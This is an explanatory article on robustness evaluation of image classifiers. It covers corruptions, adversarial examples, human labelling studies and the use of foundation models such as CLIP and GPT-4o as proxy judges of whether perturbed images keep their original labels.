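# Using pretrained foundation models as proxies for human judgement in robustness evaluation

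## Robustness tests for image classifiers and the need for a judge

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research uses the list from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "ladle", "albatross" and "suspension bridge". Researchers train the classifier on about 1.28 million labelled photographs, then test it on new ones. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. ResNet-50, a neural network used as a baseline since 2015, has a clean accuracy of about 76%.

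A robustness test measures how much of an image classifier's accuracy remains when the images change. The tester takes a photograph, adds noise or fog or repaints it, gives the perturbed image to the classifier (the tested model) and checks the answer. To check it, someone has to know what the perturbed image now shows. For a long time, people made that judgement, or testers assumed that the change had not altered the correct answer. Some researchers now use a foundation model instead, meaning a large model pretrained on broad, mostly web-scraped data that works on many tasks without retraining.

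Clean accuracy can mislead because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so a shortcut that worked in training also works in the test. If most of the benches are photographed in parks, a network can do well on benches partly by recognising parks, and nobody notices until it is tested on benches elsewhere. For ObjectNet, hired workers photographed objects while controlling factors such as the background. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that ResNet-101's accuracy falls from 67.66% on ImageNet to 32.34% on ObjectNet.

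Accuracy on clean images is also somewhat unreliable, because some of the labels are wrong. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators relabelled the test photographs of 625 ImageNet classes. For 9.6% of the photographs, the original label was not among the new ones, and another 4.3% showed no ImageNet class. A perturbed image normally keeps the label of the photograph it was made from (its source label), so it inherits any error in that label.

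### Corruptions, attacks and generated images

The simplest tests alter existing photographs in fixed ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital ones (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, giving 75 altered versions of the test set. Some corruptions, such as fog, obscure more than others, such as a change of brightness. To adjust for this, they add up a model's errors over the five severities of each corruption and divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. On that scale AlexNet scores 100 and ResNet-50 averages 76.7. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet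 on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), so it loses much of its lead on corrupted ones.

An adversarial attack fits the change to the tested model. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave the classic recipe, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Take a photograph $x$ with label $y$. For every pixel value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's training loss $J$, then move every value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

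$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. No pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, a bound that the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes as $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. In the best-known example, $\epsilon$ is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and the network's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon" although a person still sees a panda.

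Generative models allow much larger changes. To build ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for objects in odd settings, textures and materials, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", and used the object in the prompt as the correct label. Most of the images were easy, and the foundation model CLIP classified about 94% of them correctly. The researchers therefore kept only images that four chosen models all got wrong. ResNet-101 scores 12.64% on the final 4,835 images. This selection also kept mislabelled images, because when the generator draws a spatula although the prompt asked for a ladle, every competent model is marked wrong. The team needed people to remove them.

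### The oracle

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions and to attacks as follows, where $f$ is the classifier, $c$ a corruption from a set $C$, and $\delta$ a change smaller than some budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

The first is an average over corruptions, and the second is a worst case. Both compare the classifier's prediction with $y$, the label of the original photograph, and neither has a term for what the altered picture shows.

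Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples relative to an oracle, the decision process that generates the true labels for a task. For images, the oracle is often a group of human annotators. If $f_1$ is the tested model and $f_2$ is the oracle, an adversarial example $x'$ must satisfy $f_1(x) \neq f_1(x')$ and $f_2(x) = f_2(x')$, while staying close to $x$ by the oracle's own measure of closeness. Most earlier definitions left out the condition on $f_2$. That is harmless if a tiny change almost never alters the oracle's answer, which Wang and colleagues identify as an unstated assumption of earlier work. In some fields a tester can run the oracle, for example by opening an altered PDF in a virtual machine to find out whether it is still malicious, but no equivalent machine exists for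 checking whether a picture still looks like a ladle.

The assumption that a perturbed image keeps its label seems safe for a change of 0.007 per pixel, but it becomes doubtful even for changes far less drastic than generating a new image. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C among other data, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that minor changes may add too little variety to test a model well, while major ones may destroy the link between image and label. A perturbed image is valid if its human label, the class that most people assign to it under stated viewing conditions, still equals the source label.

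Asking people directly takes many workers. For ImageNet-D, 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 labelling tasks, with ten people per image. They answered whether they could recognise the object and whether it could be used as that object, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed hidden check questions. Agreement was 91.09%. ObjectNet took 5,982 workers.

Laboratory work is even slower per image, but the obstacle is the number of classes more than wages. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six new distortions because models trained on web data have already seen plenty of blur and compression. In its laboratory experiment, 19 people completed 11,400 trials in a dark room for 12 euros an hour plus bonuses. Each trial lasted at most 4.5 seconds, so all the trials together took at most about 14 hours. People cannot easily choose among a thousand class names,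 and Li and colleagues cut the list to 16. Their trials also cover at most 9% of the roughly 131,000 images in the set.

Human labels apply only to the images people saw, so a test that makes new images for each tested model needs new labels every time. In the protocol of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a judge checks the image after every step of the alteration, for up to 50 steps. On ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, that could mean some 2.5 million judgements per tested model. They point out that the judge can be a human, who is reliable but slow, or a large pretrained model, and they choose a group of models as a "surrogate oracle". A foundation model or group of models is a proxy when it labels perturbed images in place of people.

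### How a pretrained model names a picture

CLIP is the most common starting point. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training processes 32,768 image–text pairs at a time, raising the similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own text and lowering it for mismatched pairs.

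Nothing in this involves a list of classes, which is why the model can take on a list later ("zero-shot" classification). The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a ladle.", and CLIP embeds all the sentences and the image. The answer is the class whose sentence lies closest to the image:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_i)\big)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the image embedding and $\psi(t_i)$ the embedding of the sentence for class $i$. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, level with the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's training labels. Wording matters somewhat. Putting the class name into a sentence added 1.3 points over the bare word, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Bare words can be ambiguous: ImageNet has a crane that lifts things and a crane that flies. CLIP in this set-up also always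 returns some class, even for a picture of pure static, unless the user adds a cut-off.

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, takes a picture with a question, and answers in words. Many open models of this kind, including LLaVA, take their image encoder from CLIP, according to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), so the two families overlap. Such a model needs a suitable prompt to act as a classifier. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gave GPT-4o and two other models all 1,000 class names and told them to pick exactly one, guessing if uncertain.

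Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered with a name outside the list for 5.3% of photographs and the open model Qwen3-VL for 10.5%. For photographs that contained no ImageNet class, the rates were 16.4% and 24.2%. Counting these answers as errors understates how well the model recognises objects, so they convert each one to the class name with the nearest text embedding. The format of the question affects the result far more. On a sample of 625 photographs, scored against ImageNet's original labels, GPT-4o's accuracy was 99.6% when it chose between the labelled class and three random others, and 74.7% when it chose from the full list.

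In ImageNet-D, the vision-language models chose between only two names, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP scored highest. LLaVA's accuracy of 49.65% is therefore about what random guessing would give. ResNet-101 scored 12.64% when choosing from a much longer list, so the two numbers should not be ranked together.

Kisel and colleagues measured accuracy on clean photographs with corrected labels. GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) scored 82.4%, and SigLIP 2, which is newer than CLIP and also matches images to text, scored 87.1%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 90.0%. Current models probably do better.

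### Filter or labeller

A proxy can serve as a filter or as a labeller. As a filter, it only accepts or rejects images, and the accepted ones keep their source label. For example, the filter might accept an image with the source label "ladle" whenever the proxy also classifies it as a ladle. As a labeller, the proxy assigns its own label (the proxy label), and the tester scores the tested model against that label.

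| People see | The proxy sees | Proxy as filter | Proxy as labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ladle | ladle | keeps the image, right answer | right answer |
| ladle | spatula | discards a valid image | wrong answer ("spatula") |
| spatula | ladle | keeps the image, wrong answer ("ladle") | wrong answer ("ladle") |
| spatula | spatula | discards the image, rightly | right answer ("spatula") |
| spatula | plunger | discards the image, rightly | wrong answer ("plunger") |

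The second row matters most. A filter that misreads a valid image removes it, and the score doesn't show that the image is missing. If the tested model would have misread the image too, that failure isn't counted. A labeller keeps the image but gives it the wrong label, so a tested model that correctly answers "ladle" loses a point, and one that makes the same mistake as the proxy gains a point. But if an image has really turned into a spatula, a labeller can still use it, while a filter can only discard it.

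*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) tested filters meant to remove generated images that no longer show their class. The images came from a diffusion model, which produced 14 weather and style changes, such as heavy snow or pencil sketch, at graded strengths, and a sample was labelled by hand. With no filter, ResNet-50 looked much worse than it was. A filter based only on CLIP's match between image and text removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. The good images it removed were disproportionately hard, so ResNet-50 appeared to lose less accuracy than it did on the images people had approved. A combination of four similarity checks, two on text and two on image features, removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the good ones, and the accuracy curve moved close to the human version.

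The closest evidence here on labelling comes from clean photographs. Kisel and colleagues took the images where their new labels contradicted ImageNet's and showed annotators several candidate labels, including GPT-4o's, without revealing the source of each. The annotators chose GPT-4o's label, alone or with another, in about half of these difficult cases. This is better support for using a model to assist annotators than for using one alone, because people made the final choice and may have accepted a plausible label they would not have thought of themselves.

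A foundation model can replace people in either job only if the robustness score still means what it would have meant with people judging. The proxy therefore has to reproduce the human label on altered pictures, and its errors should not coincide with those of the tested model. High accuracy at recovering the source label is not enough, because a proxy that recognises a ladle where people see only clutter would pass images that people would reject. On three of the six LAION-C distortions, the best model far outperformed the best human observer at recovering that label. Whether the substitution is worthwhile depends on how closely today's models meet these requirements, and on how many human labels are needed to correct the score when they don't.

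## When a perturbed image still deserves its original label

Checking a proxy requires the right label for each image, and a badly damaged image has three candidates. Suppose we heavily blur a photograph of an albatross over the sea. The source label remains "albatross" however strong the blur. If most people now see a pale bar on a blue background and answer "airliner", then the human label is "airliner". The third candidate is the label predicted by a network trained on many thousands of photographs with exactly this blur. It might still predict "albatross", perhaps because some trace of the wings survives, or perhaps because ImageNet's airliners tend to have a different blue behind them.

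The network's answer approximates the recoverable label, the class that the best possible classifier would pick from the pixels if it knew how the test images came about:

$$r(x') = \arg\max_k P(Y = k \mid X' = x')$$

Here $x'$ is the perturbed image and $Y$ is the source label of an image drawn from the test. If the photograph is blurred further, until it is a single shade of blue, its source label is still "albatross", but people cannot say what it shows. The best classifier can only name the class that most often averages to that shade in the test. Its answer would change if the test contained a different mix of photographs, even though the image would be the same.

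The right label depends on the purpose of the test. A test of whether a car's camera is safe in fog should use the source label, because a cyclist is on the road whether or not a person could recognise one in the frame. A test of how well a model imitates people should use the human label, even where people are mistaken about the object. For instance, a company that hides disturbing pictures from its users needs to know what users will see in them. A test of raw capability, meaning how much a model can extract from poor pictures, should use the recoverable label as the upper limit and human accuracy only as a point of comparison.

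The case for keeping the source label also depends on the image showing a real object. When an image is generated from the prompt "a cyclist", there was no real cyclist, and the source label records only the prompt. If most people see something else in the image, the prompt is a weak reason to overrule them.

### Two opposite ways to fail

Most research on adversarial attacks looks for changes that people ignore but that flip the tested model's answer, as in the panda example. The opposite also happens: a change flips people's answer and the model stays put. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and then the same five researchers, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the two failures side by side. In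 the 2020 version, an oracle $\mathcal{O}$ gives each image its true class, or $\bot$ if the image has none. Start from an image $x$ that the model $f$ classifies correctly, and let $x^*$ be an altered version with $\|x^*-x\| \le \varepsilon$. Then $x^*$ is

- a sensitivity-based adversarial example if $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$;
- an invariance-based adversarial example if $f(x^*) = f(x)$ while $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot$.

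Only the invariance definition involves the oracle. It requires people to see a new class, so it excludes images that have merely become unrecognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies that case, using large perturbations that make images unrecognisable to people but don't change the model's correct answer.

Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that gives the same answer for every picture. No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust by the usual definition, but it is useless. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very hard to attack. But it can also make a picture of a 1 identical to a picture of a 4, even when people would never confuse the originals.

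Tramèr and colleagues argue that a defence built around a fixed distance has to trade one failure against the other. For an image with label $y$, they define the smallest change that gives it a new class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Pixel distance does not track what people see. If it did, every harmless change would be smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, and a defender could set the bound there. In one example, pasting a pineapple over the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph moves the image exactly as far as adding random noise that leaves the goldfinch perfectly visible. A model trained to withstand only changes below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ can therefore still misclassify images with larger harmless changes, but raising the bound would require it to keep answering "goldfinch" when the picture shows a pineapple.

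A better distance measure would not easily fix this. Building one that always places same-class images closer together than different-class ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone could then label an image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. No simple formula on pixels can therefore decide which perturbed images are valid, so deciding requires a person or proxy model that can already recognise the objects.

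### Digits that changed class

The 2020 experiments use MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which defences had achieved substantial robustness. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing for a small rotation or shift. It then altered the test digit to look more like that neighbour. One version could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Another was designed to change as few pixels as possible. It grouped the pixels that differed between the two digits into clusters and added only some of the clusters to the test digit. Its successful images differed from the originals in about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

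Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The team counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| How the digit was altered | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, by program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
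| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The 70% threshold is strict about which digits count as changed. A digit that people split evenly between 3 and 8 does not count, although its source label is clearly no longer a safe answer. Disagreement was rare on unaltered digits, with all evaluators agreeing on 98 of 100. When Tramèr and colleagues later scored models, they used the most common human answer instead, whatever its share.

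On the digits whose label had changed, the defended models agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. With changes of up to 0.4, the ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of these digits, while Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that limit, agreed on 8%. With changes of up to 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33%, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none. In a series of networks trained against attacks, a method called adversarial training, agreement with people fell as the attacks grew larger.

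One model had a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at 87% or more under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 program-made digits at that limit, it gave the source label 96% of the time and the human label 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is valid, but it guarantees agreement with the source label, which is no longer correct for many of these digits.

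This shows that the failure exists and that scoring against source labels rewards it, but not that the failure is common in ordinary tests. A limit of 0.4 is almost 13 times the 8/255 that researchers usually allow for small colour photographs. The changes were also designed to alter what people see, whereas a normal attack is designed to fool the model.

### Attack images that fool people too

Researchers long assumed that changing each pixel value in a colour photograph by up to 8/255 would not change the label people give it. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) made the same assumption in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, and expected problems to start at around 16/255, where an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer. They wanted the model to match the human label when an attack changes that label, and required nothing of it on images that people cannot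 label. Having people label images during training was too expensive, so for images whose label had changed they used the predictions of the model being trained in place of human labels.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even perturbations within the 8/255 limit can make an image's original label wrong. They wanted to know why robust accuracy was stuck at about 71% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as "horse", "ship" and "truck". They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves levelled off near 90%, however much computing power they assumed. Either the curves were wrong or something about the last 10% of the images made them impossible for the networks to classify correctly.

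Their best model scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under attack, it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, in an early preview of its image input, labelled the attacked versions from a written prompt and got 1,160 (44.12%) right.

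Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy on the full test at 90.46%, assuming that people would also get the 7,371 images that the model got right. That is 9,046 images, so the average person was right on 9,046 − 7,371 = 1,675 of the other 2,629, or about 64%. The same assumption gives GPT-4 85.31% on the full test. The human figure of 90.46% closely matches the level at which the fitted curves flatten out, though with only three people the match could be partly luck.

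To avoid crediting lucky guesses, the team counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four labellers gave the source label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, roughly 284, a majority of labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model. The paper calls these "deceptive" because the attack had added recognisable features of another animal or object. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object left.

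### What rescoring does to the result

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273. The model keeps its 7,371 correct answers, so its score rises from 73.71% to 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%. Treating the invalid images in other ways gives different scores. The first two rows of the table are published scores, and the other two are calculated from the published counts.

| Treatment of the 2,629 images | Calculation | Score |
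|---|---|---|
| Keep every source label | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Remove all 727 invalid images | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Remove the ambiguous ones, score the deceptive ones against the human label | 7,655 / 9,557 | 80.1% |
| Keep only images that GPT-4 labelled correctly | 7,371 / 8,531 | 86.4% |

The last row shows the result if GPT-4 had been the only filter and had accepted all 7,371 images that the tested model got right. It would have rejected at least 742 valid images, all of which the tested model got wrong, and the score would have been about 7 points too high. This is a harsh test of a proxy because it contains only images from the hard end of the benchmark. GPT-4 also had less information than the people, who learned from the web page that the pictures were perturbed and could see their scores there, while GPT-4's prompt did not mention an attack. In a small trial, mentioning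 the attack improved GPT-4's results by about 5%. Current models are much stronger than that preview, so 44% is a poor guide to how a proxy chosen today would perform.

Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for the average person from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them barely changes, going from 16.75 points to 16.97. So although invalid images explain why nobody can reach 100% on this test, they don't explain why the model scores lower than people.

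The count of 727 invalid images is rough. The three people were members of the research team who knew what the study was about and knew the ten classes better than most people would, so it's hard to say whether this raised or lowered the count. GPT-4 also had a vote on validity, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use these labels to judge GPT-4. But its vote could only make an image valid, by supplying the second correct answer, so the same rule without GPT-4 would have given at least 727 invalid images.

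Some of the 727 may also have been unclear before the attack. Given its clean accuracy, the model must have failed on the clean versions of about 630 of the 2,629 photographs. People made mistakes on clean photographs too. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, which implies a clean accuracy of about 85% or 89%, depending on whether the fall is relative or in percentage points. The rule compares people's answers with the source label, not with what the same people saw in the clean photograph, so it cannot distinguish photographs that the attack made unclear from those that were always unclear.

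Finally, the team only inspected the model's failures. Some of the 7,371 successes may be invariance failures, in which the attack changed what people see but the model kept the source label. These would also have to be removed, which would lower the score slightly. If 500 of the successes were invalid, the score would be 78.3%. A fair validity check would sample both successes and failures, because one that looks only at failures can never lower the score.

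### The record and the evidence since 2024

Scores on the benchmark have changed little since. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these attacks, the same model was still in first place in April 2026, with 73.71%. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds a component to that network and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figure and therefore ranks MeanSparse as the most robust of 98 models. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a different type of network. All of these scores use source labels and are about 15 points below the estimate for people.

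Later evidence of invalid images within the 8/255 limit is suggestive but thin. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a classifier that combines views of the picture at several resolutions. One attack changed its answer from "house" to "road", and another from "sea" to "mountain". Fort showed both pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, and the audience mostly gave the same wrong answers as the model. However, there were only two pictures, both hand-picked, and the audience answered together. The note's main subject is in some ways more telling. An earlier attack had appeared to break this classifier almost completely, but a programming error had let the changes add up over repeated rounds to as much as 160/255, and nobody had checked whether the pictures still showed anything. Florian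 Tramèr, the senior author of that attack, acknowledged the mistake.

A noticeable change can also leave an image's original label valid. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted over 80% of images perturbed at 8/255, but noticing a change doesn't mean seeing a different object. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered with conspicuous geometric patterns, 25 at each difficulty level, with ten classes and no time limit. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level, so almost all of these heavily altered images were still valid, while many of the tested models got much worse starting at the easy level. Six people is again a small group. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human studies of attacks that have no pixel limit, offers a more systematic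 way to recruit participants and screen out inattentive ones.

The largest recent study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), uses no source labels. It used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, for example one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers for the 1,008 resulting pictures, with ten people per picture. The classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

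The average over the four classifiers has to be 50%, because on every picture exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given person. The near-50% figures therefore show only that none of the four is closer to people than its rivals. Another 17 robust models, which had no part in making the pictures, give a better measure of the gap. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This supports, on full-size pictures, the point about MNIST that success at keeping the source label under attack does not bring a model's answers into line with human ones.

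### Information that people cannot use

So far people have been the standard, and an image they cannot label correctly has counted as an unfair test item. LAION-C, the benchmark of artificial distortions, uses a different standard. Li and colleagues tuned its five intensity levels so that either people or a mid-sized vision model would do no better than chance at the highest level, but every image keeps its source label. Critics could object that the hardest images are impossible to label, so the team ran a check to answer that objection.

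A large network that had learned from two billion web images and then from ImageNet was trained further on over 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six LAION-C distortions applied. It was then tested on the LAION-C benchmark, which has 16 broad classes.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (picture rebuilt from small pictures of similar colour) | 45.2% | 80.6% |
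| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched (shifted strips and colours) | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes laid over the object | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers laid over the object | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The gains were largest at the high intensities. To learn to classify these images, the network must have found a good deal of information about the class in the distorted pixels. Li and colleagues treat the new accuracies as an upper limit that no normal model should be expected to reach. But they are only a lower bound on how many labels can be recovered, because a better network or more training might recover more. The 19.4% of mosaics that the network still got wrong may be impossible to classify, or the network may just not have learned to classify them.

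This largely justifies keeping the source label where people fail, if the goal is to measure raw capability. The test has an answer that some program can find, and a model that finds it without special training has done something impressive. The same applies to the camera in fog, since it would be perverse to mark a system down for detecting a cyclist that its driver couldn't see.

The check offers only weak support for the labels of individual images, though. The 80.6% accuracy on mosaics is an average over easy and hard ones, so it doesn't show which images still contain their class. It also doesn't show what information the network uses. The team say that the trained network probably relies on "un-human-like" or spurious features. A mosaic preserves the rough layout of colours, and with only 16 classes, a large patch of blue is a fair hint of "boat". A network that answers "boat" because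 of the blue has recovered the source label without recognising a boat, as with the park-bench shortcut.

Recoverability by any means is also too generous a standard. Suppose someone replaces a photograph of a horse with one of a dog and sets the corner pixel to a colour that stands for "horse". A network trained on such pictures would soon score 100%, but nobody would say the picture shows a horse. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images are a milder case. No colour value in them has moved by more than 8/255, so nearly all of the original photograph is still there, and a classifier trained on enough of them might well learn to undo the attack. Many of the 727 invalid images could therefore pass the LAION-C standard.

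The two standards conflict most when people confidently see something other than the original object. If people can't tell what a distorted image shows, keeping the source label doesn't contradict their judgement, and the fine-tuning result is a decent reason to keep it. But if most people see a dog in an image labelled "horse", a tester who keeps that label isn't measuring agreement with people and needs a purpose, such as the camera's, for which the original object matters. Neither study cleanly separates these cases, because both made people choose a class, from ten options for CIFAR-10 and 16 for LAION-C. Someone who sees only coloured tiles and clicks "bird" is recorded the same way as someone who sees a bird, unless the tester also asks how sure they are or lets them answer that they can't tell.

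## How a foundation model takes the human labeller's place

An observer must be able to recognise the object in a perturbed image to judge whether the image is still valid. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used pretrained models to make this judgement in a protocol they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The protocol builds a separate set of perturbed images for each tested model. After each small change to an image, it uses a pretrained proxy model only to filter out images that are no longer valid.

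### Why put a model in the loop

The protocol responds to a trade-off in existing tests. Testers who alter photographs usually avoid changing the object much, so that the original label stays correct. They can recolour a cat's fur, for example, but if they distort its shape, the picture might no longer show a cat. Newly collected pictures can differ much more from the training photographs, but people have to label them, and the set stays the same for years after publication.

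Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that even when every label in a fixed test set is right, repeatedly ranking methods on the same images may just favour the method that suits those images. Some of their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. They perturbed images to mislead an ordinary network, then tested them on one network that had gone through adversarial training and another that had trained on perturbed images from the same process. They then made new perturbed images for each of those two networks. They scored each network by how much of its clean accuracy it kept, a measure they call Foundation Model-oriented Robustness (FMR).

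| Tested network | FMR on images made for the ordinary network | FMR on images made for the tested network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.79% | 57.79% |
| Adversarially trained | 95.96% | 66.18% |
| Trained on perturbed images | 89.10% | 69.58% |

The adversarially trained network seems to have almost no weaknesses when tested on images made for another model, but it loses a third of its accuracy on images made for it. Even when two networks were of the same type and trained by the same procedure, the one the images were made for scored 54.17%, while the other scored 66.23%. These results come from tiny images, but the gaps are large, and they are good evidence for making new images for each model.

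The drawback is that two models are no longer tested on the same images. If one scores higher, it may be more robust, or its images may have been easier. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the proxy as an outside standard for every model, to limit how far each image may change. They also argue that some outside standard is unavoidable, citing work which holds that what links an image to its label cannot be learned from data alone.

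People could provide the standard, but testing one model might need 2.5 million judgements. At 4.5 seconds each, the time limit in the LAION-C laboratory experiment, these would take one person more than 3,100 hours. Zhang and colleagues timed their automatic process on ImageNet at about 14.6 hours.

### From photograph to test image

Let $f$ be the tested model, $h$ the proxy, and $g(x,b)$ the image that the generator makes from photograph $x$ in $b$ steps. The loss $\ell$ grows as the tested model becomes less confident in the source label $y$. In slightly simplified notation, the protocol looks for

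$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' = g(x,b),\; b \le B} \ell\big(f(x'), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = y$$

This is the image that misleads the tested model most, out of those that the generator can reach within $B$ steps and that the proxy still gives the source label. An ordinary attack limits how much the pixels may change. Here the main limit is the proxy's label, which plays a role much like that of the oracle in the definition by Wang, Gao and Qi, and the only other limit is the number of steps.

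The generator is VQGAN, a network that compresses a picture into a coarse grid and rebuilds the picture from it. The experiments use pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which give a 14 by 14 grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers, which VQGAN replaces with the nearest of 16,384 learned codes before rebuilding the picture. Zhang and colleagues change the numbers in the direction that raises the tested model's loss, much as the fast gradient sign method changes pixel values. Because each cell affects a whole patch of the picture, this can change textures, colours and, to some extent, shapes.

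For each photograph, the procedure runs as follows:

1. VQGAN makes a first, slightly altered version of the photograph.
2. The proxy labels this version. If its answer differs from the source label, the procedure stops and keeps the original photograph.
3. If the proxy gives the source label, VQGAN takes another step from the accepted version, again in the direction that raises the tested model's loss, and the proxy labels the result.
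4. This continues until the proxy rejects an image or the steps run out. The last accepted image goes into the test with its source label.

The step size is 0.001, with a maximum of 50 steps. Zhang and colleagues chose small steps partly because the proxy rejected many images when they tried steps a hundred times larger.

The procedure only approximates the formula. It stops at the first rejection, even if a further step would have produced an acceptable and more misleading image. It also keeps the last accepted image without checking whether an earlier one had a higher loss. And it doesn't stop when the tested model makes a mistake, so an image may keep changing long afterwards. Whenever a rejection ends the process, the test image is one small step away from an image that the proxy labels differently. Many test images may therefore be borderline cases for the proxy, where its judgement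 matters most and is probably least reliable.

### Three models and a vote

In the final version of the paper, the proxy is a group of three models that decides by majority vote. The first, CLIP ViT-B/32, is one of the smaller original CLIP models and compares the picture with the sentence "an image of {class}". The second, CoCa, learned to match pictures with text, as CLIP did, and also to write captions. The third, ConvNeXt-T-CvSt, is an adversarially trained classifier from the RobustBench leaderboard.

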